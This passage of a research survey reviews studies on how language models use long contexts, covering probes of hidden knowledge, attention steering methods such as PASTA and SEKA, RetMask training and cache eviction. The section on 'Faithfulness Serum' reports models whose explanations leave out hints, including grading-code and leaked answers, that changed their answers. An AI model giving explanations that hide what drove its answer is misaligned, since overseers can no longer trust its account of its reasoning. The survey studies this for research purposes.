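The models that shortened their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy. In Qwen3-32B, most of the missing reasoning would have come after the first candidate answer, when the model normally checks its work. To test whether the extra text caused this, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens of finished reasoning and had the model continue from there. It stopped reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases without the extra text, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference must come from the context. A model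 can do worse on a long input without missing any fact in it, because it checks its answer less.

Other tests separate finding information from reasoning with it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B found a planted fact in every trial up to 28,000 tokens, but its accuracy at following a variable through six assignments had fallen to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), longer contexts lowered accuracy even when proofs had the same number of steps.

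It is harder to say how often this happens in working systems, where a search program may choose what the model receives. *MemTrace* (2026) examined 300 hard questions about long histories. A simple search program could reach the evidence for 279 of them, but the system answered only 59 of those. That doesn't prove that the model ignored the evidence in the other 220 cases, since the system may never have given it that evidence in a usable form. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) takes the opposite position, that the main problem is finding the evidence rather than using it. It asks models to cite the lines that support each answer, so that cases where a model cites the right evidence but answers wrongly can be identified.

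### Reciting the evidence first

If a model can recite the evidence but can't reason well in a long context, separating the two steps should help. Du and colleagues asked the model to copy out the relevant passage, then started a new prompt containing only that passage and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy also rose without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so part of the gain doesn't depend on length.

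With this method, GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about collections of documents, but nothing on the easier of two question sets at 128,000 tokens. The method depends on accurate recitation, and Du and colleagues note that it lowered open models' scores on these questions because the models recited the wrong passages. But it doesn't require anyone to know the answer in advance, as having someone else restate the information does.

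Models that reason at length may need to look up evidence partway through, which is harder than looking it up directly. *RecaLLM* (2026) compared looking up a value directly with looking it up after solving a mathematics problem that determines which value to find. The models still solved the problems but were much worse at the lookup that followed. The proposed explanation is that the model's own reasoning adds distracting text. *RecaLLM* trains models to insert verbatim quotations from the context as they reason, and restricts their output at those points so they can't misquote. Training on contexts of 10,000 tokens also improved results on contexts of up to 128,000.

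Copying more of the prompt doesn't always help. In *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 55% to 64% of problems in contexts of 64,000 tokens when less than 40% of its reasoning overlapped with the prompt. As overlap increased, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero. The pattern held among problems with the same number of steps, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it, but a model may also copy more because it is already failing to solve the problem.

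A model can quote the right passage and still answer incorrectly. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) trains models to extract and summarise evidence before answering. In one failure, the model had to choose the statement about the novel *The Vegetarian* that the text supported. It found a relevant passage but made a claim that went beyond it.

### What a probe can read and what a model can use

The findings of Lu and Karim and their colleagues depend on the assumption that the model has any information a probe can read. But a probe with enough training examples can learn to do part of the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher assigns random labels to the inputs and trains the same kind of probe on them. If the probe does almost as well on these labels as on the real ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its own ability to learn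 and is little evidence of what the model has.

Karim and colleagues also compared their probe only with chance, and the right baseline may be higher. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a forum post about a method for finding a model's "beliefs", points out that even random probes did better than 50% on true-or-false questions.

In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave models a set of rules and asked them to judge whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The answer Qwen3.5-9B scored highest was right 33.3% of the time, the same as guessing, because it was almost always "unknown". A probe on the model's internal state just before the answer was right 97.2% of the time, and 83.0% when the problems used unfamiliar words. Control probes trained on random labels had accuracies between 30.4% and 34.1%, so the probe's success depended on answer-related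 information in the state.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether this information reached the model's scores. In one example where "true" was correct, the scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". They added 3.25 to every score for "true" and 1.55 to every score for "false", which gave "true" the highest score in this example, at −2.64. They chose these two numbers to make the three answers come up equally often, without using any correct answers. The adjustment raised accuracy from 33.3% to 60.2% on the problems with unfamiliar words, and from 33.4% to 67.8% on a set in more natural language.

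Two fixed numbers can't solve logic problems, so the model's scores must already have reflected the rules to some extent. In these cases the information affected the scores, but a general preference for "unknown" outweighed it. The correction assumes that the three answers are equally common, which was true of the test sets but often won't be in practice. It also had no reliable effect on two Pythia models, and Yan and colleagues call their method observational, not causal.

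The amount of hidden knowledge a study finds also depends on its baseline. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 questions to find the average difference between a model's states for right and wrong answers. Using this difference to choose answers raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on school science questions from 44.4% to 66.5%. The 44.4% baseline came from comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer. A right answer in unusual wording can score badly on that measure, so the model might have done better if it had been given all the options and asked to choose one. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the state held knowledge the model couldn't express.

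Three other studies compared the state with different sources of information about whether an answer is right, and found small gains or none.

- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the state added about 3 percentage points or less to what simple features of the prompt already predicted.
- In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding the state to signals from the output raised the AUC by between 0.002 and 0.060.
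- Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, found that in standard tests, a probe on a model's own state did no better than a probe on another model's state. They suspect that this is because models tend to get the same questions right.

These studies mostly concern stored knowledge, and the gap may be larger for information in the prompt. In *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025) gave five models with 3 to 120 billion parameters the full description of an optimisation problem. Probes could recover properties of the problem that the models often got wrong when asked. The gap was smaller in larger models but never disappeared. However, many of these properties have to be calculated, and a probe may do some of that calculation itself.

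To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change that information and measure the effect on the answer. In the contract example, they could erase the direction that encodes "sixty" in a run where the model answers "thirty". If the logit of "sixty" doesn't change, the model wasn't using that information, at least not at that point. If the logit falls, the model was using it, but something else outweighed it, as in the experiments of Yan and colleagues. Karim and colleagues' patching can't show whether the model uses what the probe reads, because they replaced the whole output of a layer or head, which contains much more than that.

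## Does redirecting attention make models use their context?

If a model answers "thirty days" because it gives the sixty-day clause too little attention, increasing its attention to the clause should change the answer to "sixty days". Researchers have tested this by editing attention weights while a model runs and by training models to retrieve better. Most of these changes improved the answers. The main exception is an experiment from July 2026 that raised attention to a whole class of words, whether or not they mattered to the answer.

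### Subtracting the position bias

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave Vicuna-7B twenty documents and studied the questions it got wrong when the document containing the answer came tenth. The model's attention, averaged over all heads and layers, was highest for documents near the start and end, even after the researchers shuffled them. In 74% of the errors, the document that the model's answer most resembled was among the ten with the most attention.

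To separate position from relevance, they assumed that the attention to document $x$ at position $k$ is a simple sum:

$$\text{attention}(x,k)=\text{relevance}(x)+\text{bias}(k)+\text{noise}$$

They then put the same dummy document at each position and subtracted the attention it received from the attention the real document received there. As an invented example, suppose the first document gets 0.09 and the tenth gets 0.05. If the dummy gets 0.08 in the first position and 0.02 in the tenth, the corrected values are 0.01 and 0.03, so the tenth document now ranks higher.

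When the right document was in the middle of twenty, ranking the documents by the model's attention put it in the top three in only 21% of cases, compared with 15% for guessing. Correcting the attention for position bias raised this to 68%, while asking the model whether each document was relevant gave 40%. So the model's attention did reflect relevance, but position bias obscured it.

Hsieh and colleagues then redistributed attention among the documents according to the corrected values. When the right document was in the middle, this raised the accuracy of Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B by 6 to 15 points. The redistribution can also concentrate attention on the top-ranked documents, so some of the gain may come from sharper attention rather than from removing the bias. They leave open what causes the bias. Newer models mostly lack the drop in accuracy for documents in the middle, so the method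 matters mainly as early evidence that changing attention can improve answers.

### Steering attention towards marked text

A user who knows which passage matters can mark it and use PASTA, a method introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023), to direct the model's attention to it. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked tokens by 0.01, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the user marks the sixty-day clause and a head gives it a weight of 0.05, the weight on the rest of the text falls from 0.95 to 0.0095, and rescaling raises the clause's weight to 0.05 / 0.0595 = 0.84.

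The researchers steered each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept those that ranked high on every task. The table shows results for LLaMA-7B in percent. For the last column, they chose the heads without using the task being tested.

| Task | Plain prompt | Prompt with three worked examples | PASTA | PASTA, heads chosen on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a required format (JSON) | 60.0 | 84.9 | 96.6 | 88.2 |
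| Replace "he" and "she" with "they" | 71.8 | 59.1 | 96.4 | 83.7 |
| Name a person's occupation | 87.4 | 88.8 | 95.3 | 93.5 |
| Prefer a new fact to an old one (CounterFact) | 58.5 | 87.5 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

Each CounterFact prompt contains an old fact and a new one that replaces it, for example that someone who used to play basketball now plays baseball. The researchers marked the new fact and checked whether the model gave it a higher probability than the old one.

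Increasing attention to the instruction didn't always help. LLaMA-7B did worse on the JSON task with every head steered than with the plain prompt. In GPT-J, steering selected heads raised the share of answers in the right format from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share that also gave the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. Steering seems to have drawn attention away from the biography.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, developed a successor called SEKA that changes the keys of the marked tokens instead of the finished weights:

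$$k'=k+g\,P\,k$$

$P$ picks out the part of the key along directions associated with relevance, and $g$ sets the strength. The researchers found these directions by comparing the keys of the same text when it was paired with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one. SEKA doesn't need to store every attention weight, so it added only 0.03 seconds per input in Qwen3-8B, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds.

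They also tried random directions, first in selected heads and then in all heads. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, in percent.

| Task | Plain prompt | Asterisks around the marked text | SEKA | Random directions, selected heads | Random directions, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 45.0 | 57.7 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 86.1 |
| Occupation | 79.8 | 82.9 | 91.0 | 86.6 | 71.8 |
| Changing all pronouns | 90.5 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 88.7 | 37.0 |

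On CounterFact, even using random directions in all heads nearly doubled the score. Adding part of a key back to itself tends to enlarge the attention scores a token already gets, so almost any such change may emphasise the marked sentence. The choice of directions mattered much more on the pronoun task, where plain asterisks worked slightly better than SEKA.

Li and colleagues also applied SEKA to the lost-in-the-middle test, using thirty passages and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Steering towards roughly passages 5 to 25 turned the dip in accuracy in the middle into a peak. Steering fewer heads towards those passages flattened the curve in the 8-billion-parameter model without much loss at either end. Steering towards all the passages helped mainly at the start or end and sometimes made the middle worse. PASTA generally lowered accuracy, wherever the researchers applied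 it.

These experiments show that increasing attention to a passage can change a model's answer. But on CounterFact, the researchers marked the sentence that contained the answer. This requires someone to already know which text matters, as does restating the fact near the question.

### Training against a model without retrieval heads

Ma and Okazaki, in *From Interpretability to Performance* (January 2026), tried to improve retrieval without marking any text. Their method, RetMask, has a model answer ordinary user requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads switched off. It then trains the model to prefer the normal answers. The training texts were short, with about 64 tokens per request and 495 per answer.

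The researchers tested the models on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks. They used other ways of producing the worse answers as controls. The table shows average scores at 128,000 tokens.

| Source of the worse answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.4 | 44.7 |
| Model without retrieval heads (RetMask) | 48.7 | 45.6 |
| Model without the same number of other heads | 47.2 | 45.5 |
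| Model without random heads | 47.0 | 45.9 |
| Smaller model | 47.5 | 45.5 |

RetMask raised Llama's score by 2.3 points. Having a smaller model write the worse answers raised it by half as much, so only part of the improvement depends on retrieval heads. For Qwen3, switching off random heads worked slightly better than RetMask at this length, though RetMask did at least as well as every control on shorter inputs. Ma and Okazaki think retrieval is spread over more heads in Qwen3, so switching some off produces less contrast for the model to learn from.

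Llama's score for writing answers with citations had the largest relative gain, 70%, but it rose only from 3.1 to 5.3.

In Llama, the heads that the researchers had switched off gained 0.051 in retrieval score on average after training, while the other heads gained 0.001. This fits the idea that better retrieval heads improved the answers. But these scores depend partly on what the model writes, so better answers could raise them too. The training could also change other parts of the model. RetMask is therefore weaker evidence about attention than methods that edit the weights directly.

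### Explanations that leave out part of the prompt

Models can also leave out relevant context when they explain their answers. Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is C". For each type of hint, they kept 1,000 questions on which the model had switched to the suggested answer. They then asked the model for its reasons, which should include the hint if the explanation is faithful.

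They used relevance propagation to estimate how much each token of the question contributed to the answer. While the model wrote its explanation, they added a small multiple of these estimates to the attention weights in layers 17 to 19. They chose the multiple by increasing it until the text became repetitive. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's explanations that reflected the hint, as judged by another language model.

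| Hint | General question | General question, added attention | Question about outside hints | Question about outside hints, added attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained without permission | 8.6 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 62.3 |
| Answer in machine-readable markup | 3.0 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Professor's opinion | 36.1 | 47.7 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Answer in grading code | 2.8 | 10.7 | 24.5 | 25.8 |

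The added attention helped with all four hints, but most explanations still did not mention the hint after a general question. For three of the hints, asking the model directly about outside hints helped more than the added attention did.

In every scored example, the hint had changed the answer. The results therefore don't show whether the method makes explanations more faithful in general or just makes models more likely to mention whatever gets extra attention. Testing hints that had no effect on the answer would help separate these possibilities, because a faithful explanation should not give such a hint as the reason.

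Choosing the text by its estimated effect mattered. The improvements were smaller when Alon and colleagues selected tokens with attention rollout instead of relevance propagation.

### More attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks collect information from nearby text and pass it on. They found some support for this in OPT-1.3B, where replacing prepositions hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, replacing prepositions did not hurt predictions more at any distance.

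They then added a bias $\delta$ to the attention score of every function word, in all heads and layers:

$$\text{new score}_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+\begin{cases}\delta & \text{if token } j \text{ is a function word}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The strongest bias, $\delta=2$, raised attention to function words five tokens back by 16% to 24%. The table gives the effects; positive numbers are improvements.

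| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant gain |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant gain |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Possible harm, up to −5.0 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +1.6 points on average at 10–30 tokens, −0.3 at 40–90, about zero overall |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't determine how well it uses its context. In their view, function words help through the information stored in their vectors rather than the amount of attention they receive. They support this with another experiment, in which adding commas at clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions less than adding random words did. A new comma gives the model another position to gather information in, whereas the bias only changes how strongly the model draws on existing positions. However, the random words also went into random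 places, so the placement of the commas may explain part of the difference.

The researchers acknowledge several limitations. They tested only base models with up to 3.2 billion parameters, on texts of at most 512 tokens. Each LLaMA result rests on two random seeds, and they call the evidence of harm in the 3B model preliminary. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, though many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

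The shift was also surprisingly small. A bias of 2 multiplies a function word's weight by about 7.4 relative to other words, but after rescaling, the attention on function words rose only 16% to 24%. That would make sense if function words already had about four fifths of the attention, because raising all their weights together would mostly cancel out in the rescaling. PASTA can move a far larger share of a head's attention.

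It is also unclear how much the experiment tested the models' predictions. The paper reports the effects as changes in "degradation", which it defines as the fall in attention with distance, and doesn't clearly specify another outcome for this experiment.

### Does the fall in attention predict retrieval?

Dangal and Shakya also gave the models four short facts about made-up names, separated by filler text, and asked about one of them. They counted a trial as correct if the model ranked the right name above the three others, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

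| Model | Fall in average attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Correct at 10 tokens | Correct at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 36.0% | 84.0% |

They conclude that the fall in attention doesn't predict retrieval, citing the difference between OPT and LLaMA. But in their figures, models with a smaller fall in attention retrieved better. Attention fell least in OPT, which retrieved best, and most in GPT-2, which retrieved worst. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, and GPT-2 is also about a tenth of the size of the other two.

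The results within each model support their conclusion better. LLaMA and OPT got more answers right when the target fact was 80 tokens away than when it was 10 tokens away, although average attention was much lower at the longer distance. Moving the target fact further away also changed the spacing between the facts, which complicates even this comparison.

### Which text, and which heads?

The successful steering experiments and the null result are consistent with each other. PASTA and SEKA increased attention to text the researchers knew was relevant, mostly in heads they had selected. Dangal and Shakya increased attention to a class of words in every head. A comma after the sixty-day clause might hold useful information, but so might hundreds of other commas in the contract, and their method added the same bias to all of them.

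Whether the relevance of the text or the choice of heads matters more seems to depend on the task. Steering all of Qwen3-4B's heads towards the new fact greatly improved its CounterFact score, but steering them all towards the pronoun instruction badly hurt its performance on that task. None of these studies increased attention to function words in selected heads only, so we can't tell from the null result whether the choice of text or the choice of heads was responsible.

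The effect of redirecting attention may also depend on how much attention a passage already gets. In Liu's retrieval tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost no accuracy until selected heads' attention to the evidence fell to about 0.35, below which accuracy dropped steeply. If this threshold is causal, extra attention should help only when a passage gets too little. Liu measured attention without changing it, but steering experiments could test this prediction.

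### Why a repair doesn't identify the cause

If steering attention towards the sixty-day clause changes the answer from "thirty" to "sixty", the extra attention was enough to correct the answer, but the original amount may have been normal. In the earlier invented example about Poland, the text pushed "London" ahead by 3.0 and stored knowledge pushed "Warsaw" ahead by 3.5. If steering raised the 3.0 to 4.0, the model would answer "London", even if the heads that copy from the text had been working as usual. Weakening the heads that favour "Warsaw" could also correct the answer.

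CounterFact has the same problem. The model may prefer the old fact because it pays too little attention to the new one, pays too much to the old one, or learned the old one in training. PASTA raises attention to the new fact and nearly removes attention to the old one in the selected heads, so it could correct the error in all three cases.

A more convincing test would keep the attention weights within the model's normal range. Suppose a group of heads gives the clause a weight of 0.30 when the model answers correctly and 0.05 when it fails. Researchers could raise the weight to 0.30, instead of 0.84, in the failed runs and see whether the answer becomes "sixty". They could also lower it to 0.05 in the successful runs and see whether the error appears. If both changes had the expected effect, and the same changes in comparable heads did not, low attention in these heads would be a likely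 cause of the error.

### Discarding text by its attention score

Some methods for saving memory also rely on the link between attention and importance. While a model writes an answer, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This cache becomes very large for long texts, so methods such as H2O and SnapKV keep the entries for the tokens that have received the most attention and discard others.

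Dangal and Shakya warn that discarding tokens that receive little attention may remove some whose vectors hold important information. They didn't test any method for discarding tokens, and their null result is only indirect evidence because it concerns adding attention, not removing tokens. The risk is still plausible, because a small attention weight doesn't rule out a large contribution, and a clause that received little attention while the model processed the contract may become essential to a later question. Once the program has discarded the clause's keys and values, steering can't bring them back.
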